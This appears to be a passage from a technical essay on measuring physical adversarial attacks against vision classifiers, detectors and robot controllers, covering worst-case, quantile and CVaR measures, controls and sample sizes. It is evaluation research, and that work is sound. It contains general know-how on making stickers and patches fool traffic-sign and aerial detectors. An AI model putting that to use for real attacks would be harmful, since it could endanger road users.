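The average error under this family is about 39%, yet nearly every image has some small rotation and shift that makes the classifier mislabel it. Engstrom and colleagues tested whether this happens because the transformations push part of the object out of the picture. They added a black border wide enough that nothing was lost, and the grid search still caused errors on 93.45% of images.

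The two measures also lead to different conclusions about whether a remedy works. When Engstrom and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on randomly rotated and shifted pictures, its error under a random transformation fell to 9.08%, slightly below its error on untransformed pictures. Judged by average error, the problem was solved, but for 41.10% of images the grid search still found a transformation that caused an error.

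Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *ViewFool*, extended the search to three-dimensional viewpoints. They took 100 digital models of objects, trained a neural network on 100 pictures of each so that it could render the object from new positions, and searched over three angles and three directions of camera movement. The search looks for a whole distribution $p$ of viewpoints $v$:

$$\max_{p} \; \mathbb{E}_{v \sim p}\big[L(v)\big] + \lambda\, H(p)$$

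$L(v)$ is the classifier's loss on the view from $v$, and $H(p)$ is the entropy of the distribution $p$, which is larger when $p$ is more spread out. Without the entropy term, the best distribution would shrink to a single viewpoint, which nobody could match exactly with a real camera.

A ResNet-50 classifier misread the objects from 53.98% of random viewpoints and from 88.79% of viewpoints drawn from the distributions that the search found. It misread 98 of the 100 objects from the centre of their distributions. That number dropped to 91 when the researchers rendered the same viewpoints from the original digital models instead of the neural network's imitation. They also filmed eight real objects from near the viewpoints found for them. The classifier was wrong in 81% to 100% of frames for seven of the objects, and in none for the eighth, an orange.

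Because of this result, an any-condition success rate for untargeted attacks with stickers or patches is informative only beside the same search, done equally thoroughly, on the unaltered object. Suppose someone put a sticker on each of these 100 objects and reported 100% any-condition success at making the classifier wrong. The classifier already misclassifies at least 91 of the objects from some viewpoint without a sticker, so the attack gain would be at most nine percentage points.

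More recently, *AdvDreamer Unveils* (Ruan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) ran a similar search for poses that vision-language models misread, starting from a single photograph and using generative models to show the object in other poses. It reports performance losses of 65% to 80% for two recognition models, and nearly 50% for GPT-4o on describing images and answering questions about them.

In *Eva-VLA*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) tested robot controllers in the same way, using models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. In simulation, they either varied the scene at random or searched for damaging variations over 50 rounds of ten candidates. These are the average task failure rates for two of the models.

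| Model and variation | Undisturbed | Random | Searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, objects rotated | 23.5% | 56% | 83% |
| π0.5, objects rotated | 4.0% | 35% | 86% |
| π0.5, lighting changed | 4.0% | 5% | 12% |

π0.5 is clearly the more robust of the two models under random rotations, but slightly the less robust under searched rotations. The search also made far less difference for lighting than for rotation, so one can't estimate the maximum by adding a fixed amount to the average. Some of the failures under rotation may not be errors of vision, because objects can appear in any orientation, and some orientations, such as a cup on its side, may make them harder for any robot to pick up. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), a benchmark that perturbs scenes without searching for the worst case, also finds robot models more sensitive to geometry than to light, with changes to the camera viewpoint and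 the robot's starting position lowering performance the most.

### Why a search gives only a lower bound

A search tests only some members of the family, so the largest value it finds can't exceed the largest value in the whole family. One success proves that any-condition success is 1 for that object, but even a thousand failures don't prove that it is 0. The share of objects for which a study's search succeeded is therefore a lower bound on the true share.

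How much a search underestimates the true error depends on the method. The gradient-based search in the CIFAR-10 table took 200 steps and did no better than a single random guess. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the classifier's loss against rotation and shift, and found many small peaks where a method that only moves uphill gets stuck. If they had relied on gradient-based search, as was normal for attacks that alter pixels, they would have reported an any-condition error of 37% instead of 97%. Even the 97% is a lower bound, because the grid skips the angles between its points.

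Random sampling has a different weakness. If a sticker works in 1% of a family, 100 random draws will all miss that region about 37% of the time. Liu and colleagues' robot experiments suggest that such narrow regions exist. On one set of tasks, the search raised π0.5's failure rate under object rotation from 18% to 98%, but the rate fell to 18% again when they spread out the damaging distribution tenfold.

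A search that settles on one region can also miss others. *Towards Viewpoint Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, 2023) criticises ViewFool for this, because its single-peaked distribution can't represent several separate groups of bad viewpoints. *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses a mixture distribution with several peaks instead. It also provides a certified radius, a range around a viewpoint within which the classifier's answer is mathematically guaranteed. Only a guarantee of this kind can show that a region contains no failures, and it applies only to the viewpoint changes in the mathematical model, which may leave out other things that vary in a real photograph.

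The lower bound also holds only for the family that was searched. A simulator can produce failures that don't exist outside it, and a search tends to find them. ViewFool's success rate fell seven percentage points from 98% when the researchers rendered the original digital models. In *AdvDreamer*, an unrestricted search often drifted towards distorted or physically impossible images, so Ruan and colleagues added a penalty for unnatural ones. The maximum found in simulation can therefore be higher than the real-world maximum, even though it is never higher than the simulation's true maximum.

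Measured every-condition success is instead an upper bound, because testing more conditions can only reveal more failures. The 60.03% in Wang and colleagues' experiment covers six versions of each image, and the figure for all possible crops and brightness changes would be the same or lower.

Similarly, widening the family can never lower any-condition success or raise every-condition success. In Engstrom and colleagues' grid search on CIFAR-10, shifts alone could cause errors on 33.83% of images, rotations alone on 75.29%, and the two together on 97.20%. Average success can rise or fall, depending on whether the added conditions are easier or harder than the existing ones.

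The rule applies to true maxima, but the results of an imperfect search can break it. When ViewFool could move the camera as well as rotate it, the number of objects misread in the original models' renderings fell from 92 to 91. The larger set of viewpoints included all the earlier ones, so its true maximum can't have been lower.

One practical check is to increase the number of samples until the measured extreme stops changing. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, did this for image compression, measuring how far a model's internal description of a picture spreads as the compression varies. The spread rose with the number of settings tested, then levelled off after about five evenly spaced settings or 20 random ones. Compression has only one adjustable setting, whereas ViewFool has six camera parameters, and testing five values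 of each would require 15,625 views per object. Even when the measured extreme has levelled off, the samples may have missed a narrow region of failures.

Widening the family of conditions can only increase the gap between the two measures, so anyone can produce an alarming any-condition figure or a reassuring every-condition one by including enough extreme conditions. Almost no patch in Lennon and colleagues' tests worked when turned 70 degrees away from the camera, so nearly all of them have an every-condition success of 0 over the full range of angles, including those that work well from most of the road. Two worst-case figures are comparable only if they cover the same family, take the extreme over the same unit, and come from equally thorough searches.

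## Quantile and tail measures

Stickers A and B score the same on average, and with enough photographs they also score the same on both worst-case measures taken over single photographs. A *quantile measure* lies between the average and the extremes. It is the level of success an attack reaches in a given share of conditions or objects. For example, a tester might report that a sticker has a success rate of at least 0.60 in 80% of condition bins.

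### The quantile of a yes-or-no outcome

Taking a quantile of the success indicator over single photographs tells a tester very little. The indicator is always 0 or 1, so its quantiles are too. If $Q_c$ is the highest value that the indicator reaches in at least a share $c$ of conditions, then

$$Q_c = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } R_T(x') \ge c \\ 0 & \text{if } R_T(x') < c \end{cases}$$

The quantile shows only whether the expected success rate is at least $c$. Stickers A and B both have an expected success rate of 0.60, so both have a quantile of 1 for $c = 0.5$ and 0 for $c = 0.8$.

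One way round this is to score each photograph with a graded quantity, such as the detector's confidence or the classifier's loss. Suppose a detector discards boxes that score below 0.25, and two stickers each hide a stop sign from it in 80% of photographs. In those photographs, the sign's score is never above 0.05 with the first sticker but goes up to 0.24 with the second. A defender who lowered the threshold to 0.10 would detect none of the signs hidden by the first sticker, but might detect some of those hidden by the second.

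Alternatively, the tester can compute a success rate for each bin, object or site, then take a quantile of those rates. A quantile across objects would suit the 200 simulated designs of Athalye and colleagues, which include a long tail of weak ones. For stickers A and B, the natural choice is a quantile across the five bins, which are equally weighted here.

| Measure | Sticker A | Sticker B |
|---|---|---|
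| Average rate | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Rate reached in at least 80% of bins | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Share of bins with a rate of at least 0.5 | 100% | 60% |
| Mean rate in the lowest 40% of bins | 0.60 | 0.025 |
| Mean rate in the highest 40% of bins | 0.60 | 1.00 |

Attackers and defenders worry about opposite tails. An attacker who can't control where the cameras will be worries about the bins in which the sticker rarely works, so the most relevant measures are the rate reached in 80% of bins and the mean of the lowest 40%. B is a poor sticker by those measures. A defender worries about the bins in which the sticker works best, and B is the more dangerous of the two stickers by the mean of the highest 40%. The share of bins with a success rate above 0.5 is a *coverage* measure, which describes how widely the sticker works but not how well it works where it is strongest.

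Real results can also rank two designs differently at the two tails. In Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment with six versions of each image, the average-based and min-max designs had nearly equal mean success rates. On the two versions where each design did worst, the min-max design averaged 82.6% success, against 79.0% for the average-based design. On the two where each did best, it averaged 87.9%, against 89.3%. The min-max design is therefore better by the attacker's measure, the lower tail, and slightly less dangerous by the defender's, the upper tail.

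Quantiles, like averages, depend on the weights of the conditions, and they can change more when the weights change. Switching between the two sets of bin weights used earlier for sticker B changes its average from 0.215 to 0.8975, and changes the rate it reaches in at least 80% of conditions, by weight, from 0.00 to 1.00.

### Averaging inside the tail

A quantile marks where a tail begins. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the average loss inside the tail. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, first define the value at risk, which is the level that the loss $L$ exceeds in at most a share $\alpha$ of cases. CVaR is then the mean loss in the worst share $\alpha$, and a more general formula for it is

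$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(L) = \min_t \left\{ t + \frac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}\big[(L - t)_+\big] \right\}$$

where $(L - t)_+$ is the amount by which the loss exceeds $t$, or 0 if it doesn't.

For a defender, the loss in a bin is the attack's success rate there. With sticker B and $\alpha = 0.4$, the formula reaches its minimum at $t = 0.95$. Bins 1 and 2 exceed that level by 0.05 each, so the mean excess over all five bins is 0.02, and CVaR is 0.95 + 0.02/0.4 = 1.00. Averaging every bin at or above the value at risk would wrongly include bin 3 and give 0.983, an error that matters when a test has only a few bins. For an attacker, the loss is the failure rate, and B's CVaR for $\alpha = 0.4$ is 0.975.

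CVaR does not solve the problem with yes-or-no outcomes, because the CVaR of the success indicator itself is $\min(R_T/\alpha, 1)$, which again depends only on the average.

Small tails also contain little data. A tester with 200 photographs has 40 in the worst 20% but only four in the worst 2%. Mulumudi and colleagues prove error bounds for CVaR that grow in proportion to $1/\alpha$. They also show that when losses can be extremely large, a single observation can change which option has the lowest measured CVaR. This instability is a concern for graded losses such as negative log-probability, but not for success rates, which can't exceed 1.

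A tester who selects the bins with the highest measured success rates also tends to overestimate those rates, because chance raises some of them above their true values. Sticker A has a true rate of 0.60 in every bin. With 20 photographs per bin, the expected mean of its two highest measured rates is about 0.69, so A would appear to have a dangerous tail that doesn't exist.

### Probabilistic robustness

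The most direct use of quantiles in this field concerns ordinary classifiers and random noise. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, wanted a requirement stricter than good average performance but looser than resisting every possible change to an image. They allow the classifier to fail on a small share of changes, the tolerance $\rho$. For a classifier $h$, an image $x$ with true label $y$, and a random change $\delta$, the classifier passes on that image if

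$$\Pr_\delta\big[h(x + \delta) \ne y\big] \le \rho$$

The reported score, ProbAcc($\rho$), is the share of images on which the model's error rate is within the tolerance $\rho$. Each outcome is yes or no, so the quantile for a single image shows only whether the model meets that tolerance. Averaging these results over thousands of images makes the score informative.

At $\rho = 0$ the requirement is almost the worst case, since only errors with zero probability are exempt. For a graded loss, the corresponding quantity is the level that the loss exceeds with probability at most $\rho$. At $\rho = 1/2$ this is the median loss, which Robey and colleagues say equals the mean if the distribution of changes is symmetric. Symmetry isn't enough in general, because if $\delta$ is uniform between −1 and 1 and the loss is $\delta^2$, the median loss is 1/4 and the mean is 1/3. This matters little in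 practice, since Robey and colleagues are mainly interested in $\rho$ near 0.

A quantile is hard to optimise, since it can stay constant as the network changes and then jump. For training, Robey and colleagues therefore replace it with the CVaR of the worst share $\rho$, which is never lower than the quantile and is easier to minimise. For each image, the computer draws a set of random changes and adjusts the threshold $t$ until about a share $\rho$ of the losses exceed it. It then adjusts the network to reduce the excess. With $\rho = 1$ this is ordinary averaging over random changes, and as $\rho$ approaches 0 it approaches the worst case. (Their notation labels CVaR by the share outside the tail, so their "CVaR 0.95" covers the worst 5%.)

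They compared the method with *adversarial training*, in which the computer searches for a damaging change to each training image and trains the network on the changed image. PGD and DALE are two versions of it. These are the CIFAR-10 results, where a change could alter each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Average accuracy under random noise | ProbAcc(0.01) | Accuracy under a searched change |
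|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.38% | 91.31% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 84.38% | 84.15% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
| Adversarial (DALE) | 84.83% | 84.69% | 82.90% | 50.02% |
| CVaR-based | 93.82% | 93.77% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

The CVaR-based classifier's ProbAcc was 5.65 percentage points higher than the best alternative's, and it lost almost no ordinary accuracy. Its lead was smaller on the other two datasets, at 1.8 points on photographs of house numbers and 0.2 on handwritten digits.

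The last two columns of the table are the most useful for choosing a measure. The CVaR-based classifier withstood at least 99% of random changes on 88.55% of images, yet a search found a damaging change for 99.29% of images. Both figures can be right because damaging changes are a tiny share of the possible ones. In a simplified problem with two bell-shaped classes, Robey and colleagues prove that for any $\rho$ above 0, the accuracy lost by requiring probabilistic robustness shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. The accuracy lost by requiring full worst-case robustness doesn't shrink as $d$ grows.

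That result helps with noise on a CIFAR-10 picture because a random change to its 3,072 colour values is very unlikely to point in the harmful direction. Physical conditions have far fewer dimensions (ViewFool has six camera parameters), so a tester has no similar reason to expect harmful conditions to be rare. Sticker B, for example, succeeds almost every time in three of its five bins.

### The L^q family

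An earlier proposal needs no boundary between the tail and the rest. Rice, Bair and colleagues, in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, summarise the loss over random changes by

$$\|L\|_q = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[L^q\big]\Big)^{1/q}$$

With $q = 1$ this is the average. A larger $q$ gives high losses more weight, and the value tends to the maximum as $q$ tends to infinity. For sticker A's bin rates, the value is 0.60 for every $q$. For sticker B's, it is 0.60 at $q = 1$, 0.76 at $q = 2$, 0.94 at $q = 10$ and 0.99 at $q = 100$. With a yes-or-no loss the formula reduces to $R_T^{1/q}$, so this family also needs a graded quantity or a second level.

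Robey and colleagues object that $q$ has no clear relationship to robustness, which makes it hard to choose or interpret, and Robey (2024) repeats the objection in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*. The objection seems largely right, since Sticker B's 0.94 is neither its rate in any bin nor its mean over any obvious group of bins, and a defender would struggle to explain why $q$ should be 10 and not 20. Still, by Markov's inequality, the share of bins in which B always succeeds can't exceed the tenth power of this value (0.937 before rounding), or about 52%. The true share is 40%, which a tester who has the bin rates could count directly.

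For large $q$, rare high losses dominate the expectation, and random sampling tends to miss them. Rice and colleagues instead draw a sequence of changes from distributions that give increasing weight to high losses, then take the geometric mean of the resulting losses. For a standard CIFAR-10 classifier under pixel noise at $q = 1000$, this gave an estimate of 4.99, compared with 1.22 from random sampling.

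The gap was much smaller for flips, crops, rotations of up to 10 degrees and small changes of scale, where the estimates were 4.89 and 3.87. These transformations have only a few adjustable settings, so random draws come closer to the worst ones. Physical tests vary similar settings, so random sampling may work better for them than the pixel noise results imply, although these experiments were also digital.

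The choice of $q$ can reverse the ranking of two classifiers. Under pixel noise, a standard classifier had a lower loss than an adversarially trained one at $q = 1$ (0.453 against 0.733) but a higher loss at $q = 10$ (0.841 against 0.734).

### How the training methods compare

The 2022 results suggested that a classifier meant to tolerate most changes should train on the tail of random noise. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this idea more broadly in *PRBench*, with 229 models, seven datasets and 13 training methods. They measured accuracy on unaltered images, resistance to changes found by search, and two kinds of probabilistic robustness. The latter two, an average and ProbAcc, used 100 random noise samples per image.

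Robey and colleagues' ProbAcc score counts every test image, but Zhang and colleagues also changed it to count only images that the model classifies correctly without noise. They argue that a classifier that keeps giving the same wrong answer isn't robust in any useful sense. But Robey and colleagues' published formula already counts such an image as a failure, so the main effect of the change is to stop penalising a model for errors it makes without noise.

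The table gives results for one network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack is a set of strong search methods. The last column, the product of the first and third, is the share of all test images that the model gets right both without noise and in at least 99% of noise samples.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under AutoAttack | ProbAcc(0.01), correct images only | Share of all images |
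|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85% | 0.0% | 89.82% | 85.2% |
| Random noise (average) | 94.17% | 0.0% | 94.90% | 89.4% |
| CVaR | 89.91% | 0.0% | 92.56% | 83.2% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 46.34% | 98.01% | 82.2% |
| Adversarial (KL-PGD) | 87.55% | 44.77% | 98.14% | 85.9% |
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 44.01% | 98.24% | 84.8% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training usually improves probabilistic robustness as a by-product, while training on random noise barely improves worst-case robustness. They cautiously suggest that there may be limited practical need for methods that specifically target probabilistic robustness. AT-PR, a hybrid method, trains on the damaging change surrounded by the largest region of other damaging changes. It did well on both kinds of robustness but took 160 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 30 for PGD.

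The conclusion looks less secure in the last column, which counts all test images. There, plain training on random noise comes first at 89.4%, and PGD comes last. Adversarial training makes a classifier steadier on the images it gets right without noise, but it also reduces the number of those images. Which column to use depends on whether an error without noise matters as much to the user as an error with it. Excluding existing errors makes sense when measuring an attack's effect, as in Jia and colleagues' misclassification rate.

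Adversarial training has a clearer advantage when the noise is stronger than in training. With noise four times as strong, the PGD model averaged 94.85% on the images it had classified correctly, against 70.48% for random-noise training and 68.27% for CVaR. It also outperformed random-noise training under three different noise distributions. However, adversarially trained models had a larger gap in robustness between training and test images.

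CVaR training did worse here than its 2022 results suggest. Although it is the method designed for the tail, it scored lower on ProbAcc than training with plain random noise, and it took about twice as long per pass as PGD. It also appeared to resist one standard search on 33.45% of images but resisted a stronger search on none, so the weaker search again underestimated the worst case.

A sample of 100 is small for judging a tolerance of 1%. An image passes if the model is right on at least 99 of the 100 noise samples. If the model's true error rate on an image is 2%, the image still has about a 40% chance of passing. An image with an error rate of exactly 1%, which should pass, fails about 26% of the time. These errors partly cancel out over thousands of images, but a tester with only a few physical objects couldn't rely on that.

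### From digital noise to printed objects

PRBench adds digital noise to every pixel and involves no printing or cameras, so its results don't show which kind of training would best protect a traffic-sign detector from a sticker. A sticker strongly alters a small region and stays the same while the angle, distance and light vary.

Judging by literature searches, no study of physical patches seems to have applied a quantile or CVaR to success across conditions. Designers still mostly use EOT, as in *The Outline of Deception*. The closest method may be in Robey's thesis, which has a chapter on minimising a quantile of risk across "domains", meaning data from different sources. In a patch study, the domains could be sites or cameras.

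Some studies already collect suitable data. *AngleRoCL* (2025), on patches designed with text-to-image models, reports success rates at 15 angles. If the angles are weighted equally, "at least 80% of conditions" means at least 12 angles, and the worst 5% is less than one angle. The condition bins that Yuan and Zhang use to estimate a patch's operational envelope would also work. A designer could also replace the EOT average with the CVaR of the attacker's loss, to improve the design on its hardest 20% of transformations without relying entirely on the single hardest one.

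### Objections, and which of them CVaR answers

The choice of threshold is largely arbitrary, and small changes to it can reverse a comparison. The share of bins with a rate of at least 0.5 is 100% for sticker A and 60% for B. With a threshold of 0.7, A's share falls to 0% while B's stays at 60%. Quantiles have the same problem. The highest rate that B reaches in at least 80% of bins is 0.05, but the highest it reaches in at least 60% is 0.95. CVaR changes gradually with the tail share instead of jumping, but someone still has to choose the share, ideally based on how much harm a failure would do. A tester can avoid the choice by reporting all the bin rates in order, but then no longer has a single figure.

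Another objection is that a quantile doesn't depend on how bad the excluded tail is. Suppose two new stickers both have a success rate of 0.10 in four of five equally likely bins. In the fifth bin, the first sticker's rate is 0.20 and the second's is 1.00. The 80% quantile, which is the lowest rate that at most 20% of bins exceed, is 0.10 for both. CVaR does depend on the tail, since the mean of the highest 20% of bins is 0.20 for the first sticker and 1.00 for the second. Averaging the highest 40% instead would shrink the difference, giving 0.15 for the first and 0.55 for the second.

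The most serious objection for security is that an attacker may aim at the excluded tail. A tolerance of 1% is reasonable if the harmful conditions occur by chance 1% of the time, but their natural frequency no longer matters if the attacker can bring them about. The 88.55% and 0.71% in Robey and colleagues' table show how large the difference can be.

CVaR addresses this objection when the attacker has limited influence over conditions. If the attacker can make any condition at most $k$ times as likely, the highest expected success rate equals the mean success rate over the top $1/k$ of conditions. For sticker B with equally likely bins, an attacker who can make any bin up to 25% more likely can raise the average from 0.60 to 0.75, the mean of the highest 80% of bins. An attacker who can make any bin up to 2.5 times as likely can raise it to 1.00. But an attacker who can choose the exact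 condition has no such limit, so CVaR with any fixed tail share may understate the risk.

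## Measuring success with photographs and video

Averages, extremes and quantiles are all calculated from scored attempts, and each attempt on a real object requires a photograph or a stretch of video. Even with correct scoring, the resulting figure may not be meaningful if the tester leaves out a control, takes too few photographs, counts near-identical video frames as separate attempts, or assumes that a car will act wrongly because its detector fails in most frames.

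### Attack gain and the choice of control

Attack gain leaves out the failures that would happen without an attack:

$$G = R_{\text{adv}} - R_{\text{clean}}$$

Here $R_{\text{adv}}$ and $R_{\text{clean}}$ are the failure rates with and without the adversarial object. But a sticker also covers part of the sign, and a blank sticker would do the same. A tester can separate the two effects with a control object that has the same size and position but no optimised pattern. If $R_{\text{ctrl}}$ is the failure rate with that control, then

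$$G = (R_{\text{adv}} - R_{\text{ctrl}}) + (R_{\text{ctrl}} - R_{\text{clean}})$$

The first bracket is the effect of the pattern, and the second is the effect of putting anything there. A researcher who claims to have found a better pattern needs the first bracket to be large, but a defender should care about the total. If a blank sticker accounts for most of the total, the defender is worse off, because the attacker needs no knowledge of the model.

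Plain white paper can be a fairly good attack. Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero (2020), in *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples*, placed small patches between a camera and a green vase. They tested three optimised patches and a white square of the same size under 20 conditions, varying the vase's distance, the patch's position and the light bulb, and recorded 500 frames in each condition. They scored each patch by its attack gain for a hiding attack, which is the detection rate without the patch minus the rate with it, averaged over the conditions. The white square scored 0.241, which was lower than two of the optimised patches (0.536 and 0.424) but higher than the third (0.135).

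The baseline also showed that patches helped the detector in one condition. Under the LED bulb, with the vase at its closest position to the patch, the detector missed the vase in all 500 frames without a patch and found it in all 500 with the white square.

### The aerial-decal study

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, designed roof decals to hide vehicles from a camera almost directly overhead. They printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours, then restricted the decal to colours the printer could reproduce. They optimised it with EOT on simulated images of seven vehicles and tested it on 2,534 simulated views of three others. They calculated success rates using only views in which the system finds the vehicle when it has no decal. The control was the ordinary cargo marking that served as the decal's template,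 at the same size and position.

| Detector | Success of optimised decal | Success of control | Control as a share of optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 5.1% | 3.4% | 67% |
| Faster R-CNN | 2.9% | 1.1% | 38% |
| FCOS | 5.3% | 4.9% | 92% |
| YOLOv8n | 4.1% | 3.7% | 90% |

Much of the apparent success against detectors therefore comes from putting any decal on the roof. Shrestha and colleagues put the share at between 50% and 90%, although it is lower for Faster R-CNN. Even with a less restricted palette, the optimised pattern added at most 2.6 percentage points.

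The decal did better against some segmentation models, which label every pixel instead of drawing boxes. Against one of them, SegFormer-B0, it succeeded in 12.7% of views, compared with 0.1% for the cargo marking and 8.2% for a plain grey square of the same size. The pattern's effect is therefore 12.6 percentage points with the cargo marking as the control, but 4.5 with the grey square. Matching the size isn't enough to make a control neutral, so a report should describe the control and preferably use more than one.

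For the physical test, Shrestha and colleagues printed the decal, put it on two die-cast model vehicles and took 24 pairs of photographs, each pair showing a vehicle with and without the decal from the same position. A small model close to the camera looks the same size as a real vehicle far below a drone, so they could convert each distance into an equivalent altitude. This altitude was within the simulated range for 21 pairs. In all 21, RetinaNet detected the vehicle both with and without the decal.

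Zero successes in 21 trials don't prove that the success rate is zero. For zero successes in $n$ independent trials, the exact one-sided 95% upper limit, known as the Clopper–Pearson limit, is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

With $n = 21$ this is 0.133. The simulated rate for views from nearly overhead was 0.121, so the test can't distinguish a decal that works as well as in simulation from one that doesn't work at all. Shrestha and colleagues acknowledge this and estimate that telling the two apart would take about 100 pairs.

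The limit also holds only if the pairs are independent, but the 21 pairs came from only seven camera poses. Counting each pose as one trial raises the limit to 0.35, and counting each of the two vehicles as one trial raises it to 0.78. Shrestha and colleagues excluded the pair that gave the session's only success because it was below the simulated altitude range. Including every pair in which the detector found the bare vehicle gives one success in 23 and a limit of about 0.19. The 0.121 is a raw rate, with no control subtracted.

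Counting only pairs in which the system finds the bare vehicle is reasonable, but it can create false successes in real photographs. Suppose a detector finds a bare vehicle in a random 90% of photographs. A decal with no effect would then appear to succeed in 10% of the pairs that count. Taking a second photograph of the bare vehicle for each pair would measure this error. The rule can also leave the success rate undefined. Shrestha and colleagues reported the segmentation model's physical success rate as undefined instead of zero because only five of the 24 bare-vehicle photographs met the required accuracy.

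### How many photographs each measure needs

Suppose an attack succeeds in 60 of 100 photographs taken in randomly drawn conditions. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4 / 100} = 0.049$, so the approximate 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side of 0.6, is 0.50 to 0.70. Halving its width takes four times as many photographs. Such an interval means little if the photographs were taken without a sampling plan, as those of the 3D-printed turtle were.

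Estimating attack gain takes more photographs than estimating a single failure rate, because the rates with and without the attack are both uncertain. If the failure rate is 0.60 with the sticker and 0.10 without it, 100 separate photographs of each give a gain of 0.50 ± 0.11. Establishing a difference as small as that between FCOS's 5.3% and its control's 4.9% would take roughly 23,000 independent photographs of each decal. Photographing both decals in every condition would reduce that number if they tend to succeed and fail together.

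For any-condition success, the tester needs at least one photograph from the part of the family where the attack works. If that part has probability $p$, then $n$ random conditions all miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. A 95% chance of at least one hit therefore requires

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

| Share of conditions in which the attack works | Random conditions needed |
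|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

This calculation reverses the one for the zero-success limit, in which 299 independent failures put the upper limit at 1%. The table's figures hold only if the attack always works within the region. If it works there only half the time, the tester needs about twice as many conditions.

The same arithmetic applies to quantiles across sites. A tester who wants a 95% chance that at least one sampled site is above the true 95th percentile needs 59 randomly chosen sites, or 299 for the 99th percentile. The tester also needs enough photographs at each site to estimate its success rate. With 20 per site, 59 sites would require 1,180 photographs, and the estimate for a site with a rate of 0.60 would still have a margin of error of about ±0.21.

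Random photographs, however many, cannot show that the maximum success rate is below 1, because the attack might work perfectly in a range of conditions too small for the sample to find. Testers who want to estimate the maximum therefore need a directed search. It is often cheapest to search in simulation, then photograph the object in the conditions where the simulated attack succeeds most often. Testers need to reweight those photographs before including them in an average, because they overrepresent conditions that favour the attack.

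### Why video frames are not independent trials

Video produces these sample sizes quickly, since ten seconds at 30 frames per second gives 300 images, but successive frames are not independent. A car travelling at 25 mph moves only about 37 cm between frames. At 30 metres from a sign, that changes the sign's apparent size by about 1%, while the print, the light and the camera stay the same. If the attack works in one frame, it will probably work in the next.

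The vase experiment is an extreme case because nothing in the scene moved. In 53 of the 80 combinations of patch and condition, Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero recorded exactly 0 or exactly 500 detections. For $n$ frames in groups of $m$, the equivalent number of independent frames is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between frames in the same group. For the white square, the published counts give a $\rho$ of about 0.89. Treating the 20 conditions as a random sample, the 10,000 frames are worth about 22 independent photographs. The margin of error on the average detection rate is then about 0.21, whereas a calculation that treated every frame as independent would give 0.01. Recording more frames of the same scenes would hardly help, because $n_{\text{eff}}$ can't exceed the number of scenes divided by $\rho$.

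A tester should count whatever varies independently and matters for the claim, such as prints, sites or drives, rather than frames. Fifty drives past one printed sticker show how its success varies between drives, but not whether a second print of the same file would work as well. The simplest analysis is to calculate one success rate per drive and base the confidence interval on how much those rates vary. Another option is the cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples whole drives with all their frames.

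Shrestha and colleagues applied the cluster bootstrap to vehicles in their simulated results. With only three test vehicles, one resample in nine consists of the same vehicle three times. As they point out, a 95% interval can therefore exclude zero only if the decal has an effect on all three vehicles, even with 2,534 views.

### Drive-by tests and laboratory rigs

Early physical studies had no standard test procedure. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov et al., 2018) proposed one with two stages. The researchers first photographed a sign with a stationary camera at set distances and angles, then filmed it from a car driving towards it in uncontrolled conditions. Black and white stickers on a stop sign produced the attacker's chosen label in 100% of the stationary images and 84.8% of the video frames. Against a second classifier, stickers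 succeeded in 80% of the stationary tests and 87.5% of the frames.

The attack succeeded more often in the stationary test in one case and in the drive-by test in the other. These results are consistent because the tester chooses how much each distance and angle counts in the stationary test, while the car's speed and route determine this in the drive-by. The drive-by is closer to real use, but nobody can repeat it exactly with a control sticker.

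To compare patches, the 2025 study *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* changed only the pattern shown on a screen. It also controlled the laboratory's lighting and varied the camera angle by up to 45 degrees sideways and 20 degrees vertically. A blank screen and a patch of random noise served as controls. With both, the detection score tended to fall as the camera moved away, so without them a tester might have attributed some of that fall to the optimised patches. The effect of the optimised patches was erratic, with large jumps between neighbouring distances.

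Tests that show a pattern on a screen leave out printing, which can change the pattern considerably. In the chart that Shrestha and colleagues printed, the colours were on average about 46% less vivid than requested. The 2025 study also tested its patches physically on detectors they weren't designed for, but gives no figures because the results "were not good enough to be reported". Because of omissions like this, published success rates overstate how well physical attacks work.

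A laboratory rig can measure how much more effective one pattern is than another, and a drive-by can estimate how often a given car will misread a given sign. I would want a drive-by for any claim about traffic, with enough separate drives past the bare sign and past a sign with a plain sticker to estimate how much the adversarial pattern adds.

### Runs of frames and object tracking

A driving system rarely acts on a single frame. A *tracker* links detections across frames and keeps following an object when detections are briefly missing. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes a recommended setting in which the tracker starts following an object after six consecutive detections and drops it only after 60 consecutive frames without a detection, which is two seconds at 30 frames per second.

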